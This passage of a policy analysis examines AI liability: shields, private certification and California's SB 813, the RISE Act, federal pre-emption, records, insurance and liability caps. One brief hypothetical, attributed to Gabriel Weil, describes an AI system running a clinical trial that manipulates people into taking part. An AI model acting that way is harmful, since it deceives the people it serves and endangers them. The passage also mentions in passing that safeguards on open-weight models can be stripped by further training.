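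Raising the standard is harder for frontier AI than in the model. Evaluation is too immature for a regulator to list everything a careful developer should do, and a liability shield protects the developer even when harm results from something the list leaves out. Legislatures also amend bills, so a standard written for one liability rule can end up attached to another.

### Why a shield might still be worth having

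Developers cannot know what a court will demand of them in five years. If complying with regulation shields them from liability, they can know in advance what is required. A regulator may also know more than a court about some dangers, especially those involving national security, and it judges a developer's precautions without the hindsight that follows a disaster.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, set out when these advantages justify full immunity. In their model, a firm decides whether to operate and whether to take precautions. Its activity is worth more to society than to the firm, as is often true of new technology, and both courts and regulators sometimes mistake a safe firm for an unsafe one or an unsafe firm for a safe one.

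Suppose an AI model is worth $100 million to society but would earn its developer only $4 million. It has a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, and no precaution would reduce that chance. The expected harm is $20 million, so releasing the model would bring society a net benefit of $80 million. But if a court would wrongly find the developer careless after one in four such accidents, the developer expects to pay $5 million in damages, more than it would earn, and keeps the model off the market. A regulator would secure the $80 million benefit by recognising in advance that the developer had done all it should and granting it immunity.

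The regulator might also clear a model that needs a fix. Suppose another model, equally valuable, has a 20% chance of causing the same accident, which its developer could reduce to 2% by spending $10 million. If the regulator clears the model by mistake, an immune developer skips the fix, and society bears $200 million of expected harm for $100 million of benefit. If the chance without the fix were only 5%, the benefit would still exceed the expected harm by $50 million.

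In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, full immunity for compliant firms is best when the activity is worth more than the expected harm from unsafe firms that skip their precautions. Otherwise, victims should still be able to sue compliant firms, but for reduced damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that pre-emption might be efficient for vaccines and other drugs, but not for airplanes.

On this reasoning, a shield makes more sense for an AI tool that drafts office email than for one that could help attack a water supply. The economic model also leaves out the judgment-proof problem and assumes that the government cannot subsidise the activity. If the government could, it might pay developers for the wider benefits of their work and leave victims' rights intact.

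### Ball's private certifiers

Protection from lawsuits can also persuade developers to join a voluntary scheme. Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that governments authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers. A developer that chose to join and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability (liability for negligence and similar wrongs) when customers misused its models. Civil rights and consumer protection statutes would still apply.

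Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. He notes that developers update their models almost weekly and that many thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have failed to cover those models. He would therefore regulate the company as a whole, including the models it uses only internally. Several certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, with safeguards against a race to the bottom.

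Whether this bargain improves safety depends on what the certifiers demand. Without certification, the firm in Shavell's example spends $89 on care and expects to pay $10 in damages, so it would accept any certificate that cost it less than $99.

- If the certifier demands $95 of care, the firm joins and expected harm falls from $14 to about $7.
- If the certifier demands $75 of care, the firm joins and expected harm rises to about $55.
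- If the certifier demands $105 of care, the firm stays out and nothing changes.

Only a standard between $89 and $99 both attracts the firm and makes it safer. A firm choosing between certifiers that demand $95 and $75 would pick the cheaper one. Competition would therefore tend to push the standard down unless the government refused to authorise lax certifiers, which would require much of the expertise that Ball thinks governments lack. Victims would lose their compensation even under the $95 standard.

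Ball's shield would cover some of the worst cases, such as criminals using a model to shut down a water supply, because they involve misuse. This may reduce safety less than expected. In the earlier example of a developer facing both fraud and disaster, an $80 million safety requirement made liability for the disaster redundant, so shielding the developer from that liability would not have changed its behaviour. But liability was working well against the fraud, which is also misuse. A shield covering all misuse would therefore do more damage than one limited to dangers for which certifiers demand more care than liability would induce.

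### How SB 813 lost its shield

California considered a similar bargain in Senate Bill 813. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself, and Ball was a fellow there. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2025 version, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes broader protection than Ball proposed. If a model or application had a valid certificate when the harm occurred, defendants would have had a full defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence was not limited to misuse, and it would have protected businesses that used the product as well as its developer.

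The committee gave the example of a company that buys a certified application for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer. The committee added that businesses would have a reason not to examine certified products, because then nobody could show that they had caused harm intentionally. Developers have the same incentive when they are liable only for dangers they know about.

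The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win clients. The worst penalty a certifier faced was losing its official designation. The Attorney General, who granted designations, could not modify a certifier's plan and would rely largely on the certifier's own audit of its independence.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, objected that if certifiers set good standards, a company can already argue in court that meeting them showed reasonable care, so the defence would matter most when the standards were poor. This argument is persuasive if courts judge care accurately. If they make mistakes, as in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, the defence also protects careful developers from wrong verdicts. But SB 813 gave careless developers the same protection and did little to ensure that certifiers could tell them from careful ones.

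Industry groups also had objections. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill did not define terms such as "heightened care", and TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred established standards bodies. The shield was then narrowed in stages.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Full defence, except for intentional misconduct |
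| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took due care |
| January 2026 | No defence in the Senate's summary of the bill |
| Signed on September 9, 2026 | Relevant but not conclusive |

The April 2025 presumption would have protected only developers, and victims could have overcome it if the court found that their evidence contradicted it. It might have added little, because victims who sue for negligence already have to prove a lack of care. Its practical value would have depended on how much weight judges and juries gave the certificate.

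By January 2026 the bill faced a different objection. In the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), TechNet complained that the verification scheme "lacks clear incentives". The complaint had some merit, because developers had less reason to volunteer once the bill no longer offered a liability shield.

SB 813 lost its liability defence before Governor Newsom signed it. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides that an audit performed under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The clause doesn't require the developer to have passed the audit, so victims could presumably cite a bad result. SB 1047 would have treated a developer's safety protocol in much the same way.

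The law does not require developers to hire an auditor. It also does not make a developer liable solely for failing to meet one of its standards, so breach does not replace proof of fault. A state agency has until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for approving expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, so the evidence clause may have little effect before then.

An audit could be valuable to a developer even if it served only as evidence. If the audit halved the victims' chance of winning, the firm in Shavell's example would save about $7, so it would pay up to that much for the audit. Governments can also offer rewards that don't reduce victims' rights. For example, Trout and colleagues recommend recognising effective private standards in regulatory guidance or when governments buy AI products.

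Audits can also help victims prove a breach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which passed that state's legislature in May 2026 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law. A victim who obtained the report would have a much easier case than one who had to reconstruct the developer's conduct, but the bill gives state officials access to the full report and the public only a summary.

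### The RISE Act: immunity in return for disclosure

A federal bill offers developers immunity for publishing information. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, concerns AI products that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in serving clients. A developer would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors if, before release, it published

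- a model card, which describes the product's training data, test methods, performance and limitations;
- the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, from which it could remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety;
- clear guidance for professionals on known failures and appropriate uses.

The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Where it applied, it would pre-empt state-law claims, except those based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Lummis's office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that this is not "blanket immunity", because the professionals remain responsible for their advice.

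Under the bill, a developer could earn immunity for an unreliable product by accurately describing its flaws, without fixing them, provided that releasing it was not reckless. The developer would still have some reason to improve the product, because doctors who have to pay for wrong doses will prefer reliable software, and a developer can charge more for it. This incentive works only if doctors can judge reliability from the published documents. The bill may also move liability from a developer that can pay damages to a professional who cannot.

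The immunity extends beyond suits by clients. If an engineer relied on an AI product to design a bridge and the bridge collapsed, an injured driver apparently could not sue the product's developer.

The bill also gives developers a reason not to look for problems. A developer that discovers a new and material way for its product to fail has 30 days to update its documents. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity for later harm that the delay causes. A developer that never discovers the failure has nothing to update. A duty to keep testing after release would close this gap, but the bill does not include one.

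The RISE Act would not affect a suit over the attack on the water supply, because the attackers were not licensed professionals serving clients. It would mainly affect suits over ordinary errors, where liability usually works best.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, and the leading proposals differ on how to treat state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

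In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In return, the federal government would gain the power to impose civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and to issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer's activities when there is an imminent risk of catastrophe (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

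In November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

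The effect of these proposals depends heavily on whether victims can still sue. Suppose the federal standard requires $70 of care from the firm in Shavell's example, while the firm's state requires $80.

| What federal law removes | Care | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $89 | $14 |
| The state standard | $89 | $14 |
| Lawsuits | $80 | $34 |
| Both | $70 | $91 |

Removing the state standard makes no difference while victims can sue, because liability already leads the firm to spend more than $80. Removing lawsuits alone adds $20 of expected harm. Removing both adds $77, because each limits the harm when the other is absent. The state standard would matter more if the harm from a catastrophe far exceeded the developer's assets, because liability would then be weak.

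The FRONTIER Act would probably not bar most lawsuits. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the bill preserves generally applicable law. Ordinary negligence law normally counts as generally applicable. But a developer might argue that a verdict holding it liable for not hiring an outside auditor imposed a new obligation in a field reserved for federal law. Adding a sentence to the bill stating that it does not bar claims for damages would remove the doubt.

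The case for pre-emption is mainly about cost and consistency. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. His group estimates that pre-emption would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

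Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but objects to stopping states from acting for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If that pace continued for three years, the length would grow about 500-fold. A federal standard that states could not supplement might be badly out of date well before the three years ended.

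States can also weaken their AI laws without a federal statute requiring it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate them. xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI law in court, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a law based on giving people notice. The center said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

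### Medical devices, drugs and AI

In American medicine, federal approval already blocks some lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pre-empts tort claims against the makers of medical devices. The statute barred states from adding safety "requirements", and the Court held that ordinary tort duties counted as requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over the warnings on an approved drug. Device and drug makers therefore face different legal risks, even though the same agency approves their products. A few words in the pre-emption clause of an AI law could similarly decide whether victims keep their right to sue.

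Schwartzstein and Shleifer's case for immunity is strong for drugs, and it could extend to an AI model that helps scientists find new ones. But evidence that a liability shield did little harm in medicine would be only weak support for shielding frontier developers from claims over catastrophic harm. Medical devices get their protection after approval by a public agency that can keep a product off the market, whereas California's March 2025 proposal would have given similar protection to products approved by private certifiers that developers could choose themselves. A device also stays largely the same after approval, while a developer may change its model within weeks. And a faulty device mainly hurts the patients who use it, while an attack carried out with an AI model can hurt thousands of people who never used the model.

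In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs. He called for mandatory testing and for the power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. For immunity purposes, a model capable of causing a catastrophe is closer to an airplane than to a drug, because the harm from one wrongly approved model could exceed the benefit of releasing it. Even if a regulator gained the powers Amodei wants, Schwartzstein and Shleifer's analysis would support reducing the damages that compliant developers owe, but not eliminating those damages.

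## Tracing harm and paying for it: records and insurance

A right to sue is worth little if victims cannot tell whose model harmed them or if the developer cannot pay. Shavell's model represents the first problem as a low *q*, the chance that victims sue, and the second as a low *y*, the firm's assets. Records of training runs, models and incidents can raise *q*, and required insurance or reserves can raise the amount a firm is able to pay.

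### What each repair is worth

A firm in Shavell's example could cause $100,000 of harm but has only $5,000. The first four rows show what it would do under liability alone. The last row adds the $86.12 standard that a regulator would choose if there were no liability.

| Situation | Care | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 to pay with, 65% chance of suit | $58 | $308 |
| Better records raise the chance of suit to 90% | $61 | $222 |
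| Insurance or reserves raise the money to $50,000 | $81 | $31 |
| Both | $84 | $22 |
| $86.12 standard, with any of the above | $86 | $18 |

Under liability alone, expected harm is inversely proportional to *q* × *y*. Better records therefore reduce it by 28% whether or not the firm is insured, and ten times as much money reduces it by 90%. Better records can reduce harm only so far, because even if victims always sued, a firm with $5,000 would still cause $200 of expected harm.

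Tracing matters more for a rich firm whose harm is hard to detect. If a firm has $50,000 and a 5% chance of being sued, the expected harm is $400. Doubling the firm's money would halve that to $200, but raising the chance of being sued to 65% would reduce it to $31.

The standard makes all four liability settings redundant for this firm, because none of them would lead it to spend $86.12. Liability would add to the standard's effect only if *q* × *y* exceeded $55,000, which would require a little over $61,000 in assets or cover at a 90% chance of suit. Insurance would still pay victims, even if it prevented no harm. But if the standard, the records and the insurance shared one compute threshold, as SB 1047's duties did, a dangerous model below it would be covered by none of them.

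### What records can prove

Suppose that after the attack on the water supply, investigators have a 50% chance of discovering that the attackers used an AI model and an 80% chance of then identifying which one. If they identify it, there is a 60% chance that a court accepts that the attack would have failed without it. The victims' chance of winning is the product of these three probabilities, or 24%. Different records raise different probabilities among the three.

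| Record | What it can help show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compute record | Who trained a model, when, and with how much compute | Whether the attackers used that model |
| Model registration | Who released a model, and in which versions | Whether someone has since altered a copy |
| Incident and usage logs | What a user asked for and what the model did | Whether the attackers could have managed without it |

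If compute records and registration made identification certain, the victims' chance would rise to 30%. If usage logs instead raised the chance of discovering the model's role to 80%, the victims' chance would rise to 38%. Both changes together would raise it to 48%. These figures are invented, but compute records probably have the smallest effect in most cases, because a model that people use through its developer's own website is easy to identify.

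No compute record can establish causation. The attackers may have found the same instructions in a manual, and the size of a training run doesn't show whether they did. In *AI liability enters the real world*, a note on an incident at OpenAI, the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper draws on an analysis by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts. The firm expects judges to reject the excuse that "the AI did it" and to ask the usual questions about duty, foreseeability, causation and reasonable care.

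To prove negligence, victims also need evidence of what the developer knew and did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that many laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for outsiders to establish liability. Internal records could fill that gap. Under a formula that American courts take from a 1947 case about a barge, a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply figures for the probability and size of the loss, which are normally speculative.

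Developers worried about lawsuits have a reason not to keep usage logs, because logs raise victims' chance of winning, from 24% to 38% in the example. A legislature could require logs and let courts presume, when a developer has none, that its model contributed to the harm. If that presumption raised the victims' chance to 60% when logs were missing, keeping them would be safer for the developer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a broader trend towards rebuttable presumptions that move part of the burden of proof from victims to developers and deployers.

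The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, goes further with a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It argues that proving negligence is an impossible burden when the relevant choices are "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Strict liability would make records of fault less important, but not records of use, because victims would still have to connect the harm to a frontier model.

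The institute also says that developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to the smaller companies that build on their models. If so, better tracing could leave liability with a company that has little money and no way to test the model.

### Modified open-weight models

Records help least when a developer has published its model's weights. Someone could download them, remove the safeguards with a little extra training and post the altered copy, which attackers could then run on their own computers. The original developer would have no logs of the attack. The person who altered the model may have used far too little compute to have to report it, since even 1% of a training run at the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations is only 10^24 operations.

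Investigators might still show that the attackers' model was derived from a registered one, but that would not settle who should pay. A court would have to decide whether the original developer should have foreseen the modification, and whether the modifier created the dangerous ability or exposed one the model already had.

Holding only the modifier liable would deter very little, because a hobbyist with $50,000 is judgment-proof for almost any serious harm. Holding the original developer liable for every later version would give it a strong reason to check how easily others can remove its safeguards, but would also make it pay for dangers that other people added. A reasonable compromise is to hold the developer liable only for harm from abilities that the original weights already contained. The useful evidence would then be a pre-release evaluation in which testers removed the safeguards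 and recorded what the model could do.

Even that depends on someone having run the test. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, concludes that rules enforced before harm occurs are "urgently required". Under these rules, government bodies or neutral experts would check that developers investigate and reduce the risks of their models.

### Why insurance can reduce care

An insured firm can pay for more of the harm it causes, but it also loses less when it causes harm. Economists use the term moral hazard for the resulting drop in care. Whether insurance makes the firm safer depends on whether the insurer ties the premium or the policy's conditions to what the firm does.

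The table returns to the firm with $5,000 and a 65% chance of suit, and gives it $50,000 of cover on different terms.

| Terms of the policy | Care | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Premium fully reflects the firm's care | $81 | $31 |
| Premium reflects half of any change in expected claims | $74 | $62 |
| Flat premium, and the firm pays the first $5,000 of a claim | $58 | $308 |
| Flat premium, and the firm pays the first $1,000 of a claim | $42 | $1,538 |

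With a flat premium and a $5,000 deductible, the firm takes the same care as it did without insurance. Victims collect more money but are no safer. If the deductible is only $1,000, expected harm is five times what it was without insurance.

An insurer that cannot calculate the right premium can still refuse to cover any firm that spends less than $81 on care. This works as well as perfect pricing if the insurer knows what to require and can check that the firm does it. Reserves avoid moral hazard because the firm is risking its own money, but a start-up may be unable to set aside enough.

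### When insurers work as regulators

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates depends on how distorted the developer's incentives were before it was insured, and on whether the insurer has the means and motive to correct them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, though it did not fund the research.

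The usual argument for requiring insurance is that developers are judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay the damages they owe. Trout finds this less important than he had expected. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions in 2025. A claim that large could plausibly have bankrupted start-ups, although some might have raised new money to pay it. He thinks other distortions matter more, including the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy, and founders who underestimate rare disasters. An annual premium makes managers account for a remote, uncertain loss as a regular expense.

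Limited assets look like a more serious problem when the harm is far above $20 billion. In the earlier example, a developer with $4 billion in assets could cause a $100 billion disaster and had a 50% chance of being sued if it did. Liability left a 0.5% chance of disaster. Suppose the developer also had to carry insurance that paid only after its own assets ran out, with premiums that fully reflected how much care it took. A $2 billion policy would reduce the chance of disaster to 0.33%, and a $20 billion policy would reduce it to 0.08%. First-best care would reduce it to 0.01%.

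Trout's review of other industries suggests that insurers are most likely to improve safety under these conditions:

- Liability is clear and preferably strict. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to help its client avoid blame than to prevent harm, and some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who bury damaging information.
- A few large clients hold large policies. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.
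- The possible loss is catastrophic. Insurance against small, frequent pollution has sometimes made it worse, while insurance against disasters such as leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced them.
- The insurer specialises in the risk and faces little competition, so rivals cannot take the benefit of its safety research. Mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, have the best record.

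Strict liability is especially important when there is only one insurer. Under a negligence rule, courts in practice compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can keep claims down by keeping the common standard low. It would help companies that lag behind to catch up, but would have little reason to pay for research showing that the whole industry should do more.

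Given these conditions, Trout rejects a broad requirement that many AI companies carry about $100 million of cover. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and learn about the risk only from claims. The largest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and would not challenge its judgment. He prefers to require only the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, with no captives and no exclusions for biological weapons or infrastructure failure. The developers could form a mutual insurer. If they did not, the government could force insurers to pool the risk.

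The design is sensible, but it fits accidents better than attacks. Trout acknowledges that losses criminals cause on purpose, as in the water supply example, are harder for insurers to handle.

### The nuclear precedent

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends strict, exclusive and capped liability for AI developers in catastrophes and near-catastrophes, with mandatory insurance. The proposal is modelled on American nuclear power. Nuclear operators need a federal licence and must carry insurance, which insurers pool their capacity to provide. The law channels liability for an accident to the operator, so victims need not work out which supplier was at fault, and it caps total liability.

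Nuclear insurers behave somewhat like regulators. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the required cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Operators that join the industry's mutual insurer must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and this led to the dismissal of the utility's two top executives.

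In the nuclear industry's early days, no insurer would cover a plant, and both insurers and operators insisted on a government backstop before they would take part. The government later phased out its indemnity and replaced it with cover that the operators share.

Nuclear insurance shows that insurers can learn to inspect a frightening new technology and price its risks. It is weaker evidence that insurance made nuclear power safe, because the government was licensing and inspecting the same plants. Nuclear plants are also few and fixed in place, whereas anyone can copy published model weights.

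### Caps as subsidies

A cap on liability makes insurance cheaper and easier to find, but it can also leave victims or taxpayers with part of the cost. Suppose a firm in Shavell's example can pay the full $100,000 and faces a 90% chance of suit. It spends $91 on care and leaves $11 of expected harm. If the law caps liability at $50,000, the firm spends $84 on care and expected harm doubles to $22. The firm saves $7 by imposing $11 of extra risk on others. A standard requiring $86.12 of care would limit the increase in expected harm to $7.

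For a firm with $50,000 or less, the cap changes nothing, because bankruptcy already limits what it can lose. Trout uses this point to defend caps, arguing that if the cap is well above what a developer could pay and the developer must insure, victims are better off than under unlimited liability that nobody can collect on. He also argues that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would not increase care and would only reduce how much AI developers build. In Shavell's formula, however, each doubling of the sum at stake adds $7 of care and halves expected harm, however large the sum already is. Nobody has the data to say which is closer to the truth for frontier AI.

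This defence also has a practical gap. If insurers will cover only about $20 billion, someone else, probably the government, would have to cover the rest of a $200 billion cap. Trout notes in a 2025 article that federal programmes for nuclear and terrorism risk charged essentially flat rates. A flat rate does not reward care, so a government backstop could restore the moral hazard that careful private insurers had removed.

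### The insurance market in 2026

According to Trout and colleagues, most insurance against AI risk in 2026 is silent cover, meaning that older cyber, professional and general liability policies cover it by accident because they neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers have not priced this risk, so the cover gives their clients no reason to take care. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, yet only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

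Insurers have begun to add AI exclusions, and policies that explicitly cover AI are new and inconsistent. Trout and colleagues think explicit cover could reach the billions by 2030 if the industry shares incident data, standards and risk models. Many contributors to their report work in insurance and would benefit from that market.

Catastrophes are mostly uninsured already. In a 2025 article, Trout calls it "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude critical infrastructure failure, so they probably wouldn't cover the attack on the water supply. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few to offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. He expects no offers much above $500 million. Private insurers are therefore most willing to cover ordinary losses,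 which developers already have a fairly strong reason to prevent.

Insurers are cautious partly because they have little loss data, and what they have soon goes out of date. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers cope with risks they know about but cannot measure well. In 2017, two large cyberattacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums. Insurers did far worse with dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic.

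Trout and colleagues suggest using evaluation scores in place of missing claims data. That could reward safer developers, but weaknesses in testing would also affect insurance. If a regulator and an insurer both relied on an evaluation that missed a dangerous ability, the regulator would clear the model and the insurer would undercharge for it. Insurers could instead use crude measures such as a company's size and sector. Large deployments would then cost more to insure, but a developer would save nothing by making its model safer.

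Correlated losses are a harder problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million because its AI agent fails. Claims average $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, claims exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the businesses depend on the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the year, so the insurer would need resources of about $190 million if failures are independent and $10 billion if they happen together.

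Three companies' models underlie more than 80% of AI deployments, so Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures at those companies. They also warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, treats correlated losses as a reason to limit liability itself. If AI financial advisers had to pay whenever their clients lost money, a market crash would produce claims against all of them at once, for losses that none of them could have prevented. This argument is weaker when the losses come from a flaw in a widely used model, because the developer can look for the flaw and fix it.

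### Risks too large to insure

In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way to charge developers for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to pay for. When an AI system causes harm that a court can compensate, but that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, the company responsible would pay punitive damages for the larger risk as well as compensation for the harm. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to recruit patients honestly for a drug with dangerous side effects, so it manipulates people into taking part.

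The punitive damages needed to make a developer face the full risk of a disaster could be more than it can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 1% chance of causing a $10 million incident that reveals the same flaw. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million, so a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller incident. A developer with $4 billion could not pay that. If the smaller incident had a 10% chance of happening, $1 billion would be enough.

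Punitive damages therefore work best when small failures are much more common than disasters. Otherwise, they need to be backed by insurance. They also face a legal obstacle in the United States. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and the award in this example is a thousand times the compensation. Punitive damages would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal depends on reliable incident records.

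Benjamin Gil Friedman suggests spreading the cost across the industry instead. Under his plan, which he summarises in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), frontier companies would be jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible company could pay. This would make far more money available for compensation, but a developer with $4 billion would still lose only $4 billion, so its own incentive to prevent harm would hardly change. Friedman explains in Lawfare that the plan relies on the other companies to monitor the developer. They would need some way to make it act on their concerns.

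In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua examine what liability can achieve for partly autonomous products, such as self-driving cars, when extreme harm makes full payment impractical. In their model, making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can improve welfare by discouraging excessive autonomy, even if it also sets back research. A well-designed liability rule can produce both the right level of autonomy and the right amount of research into general safety.

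However, when companies can do research aimed specifically at extreme risk, Chen and Hua find that liability cannot achieve full efficiency and that regulation limiting the extreme risk can perform better. A likely reason is that larger damages for ordinary accidents reward research that prevents them. A developer would not lower its legal bills by spending the same money on preventing a disaster that had never happened.

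## How developers shift effort when rules are added

A new safety rule can change how much safety work is done, who does it, which models receive it and which dangers it covers. Products can become less safe if the rule lets one company leave the work to another, or draws attention away from dangers that nobody tests for.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

Many AI products are built by two companies. One trains a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how the two companies respond when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

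The regulator announces the floors first, and the companies agree how to share the revenue. The base developer then raises the model's safety from zero to *b*, and the specialist raises it further to *s*. The product earns revenue in proportion to *s*. If all the cost and revenue parameters are 1 and the companies split revenue equally, their profits are

- *s*/2 − *b*² for the base developer;
- *s*/2 − (*s* − *b*)² for the specialist.

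Costs rise with the square of the investment in safety, so each further unit of safety costs more than the last. With no rules, the base developer invests 0.25, and the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the base developer has done. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator imposes a safety floor of 0.49 on the specialist alone, slightly below the product's current level of 0.5. The base developer can now stop investing, because the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.49 by itself. That costs the specialist about 0.240 and earns it 0.245, so it makes a small profit and stays in business. The base developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

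Without the floor, this strategy would have failed, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25 and the base developer would have earned half of 0.25 instead of half of 0.49.

By the same formulas, a base developer that invests nothing under a specialist floor of *f* earns *f*/2, which exceeds 0.1875 when *f* is above 0.375. Any specialist floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore makes the product less safe. Safety falls most, by a quarter, just above 0.375.

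| Floor on base developer | Floor on specialist | Base developer's investment | Final safety | Base developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

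A floor of 0.25 on the base developer restores safety to 0.5, because the base developer can no longer leave its share of the safety work to the specialist. Floors of 0.5 and 1 double safety and raise both companies' profits by a third. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue from it, so without rules both do less than would maximise their joint profit. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the base developer had invested. The floors make these promises binding, which Laufer and colleagues suggest might help explain why some companies call for regulation.

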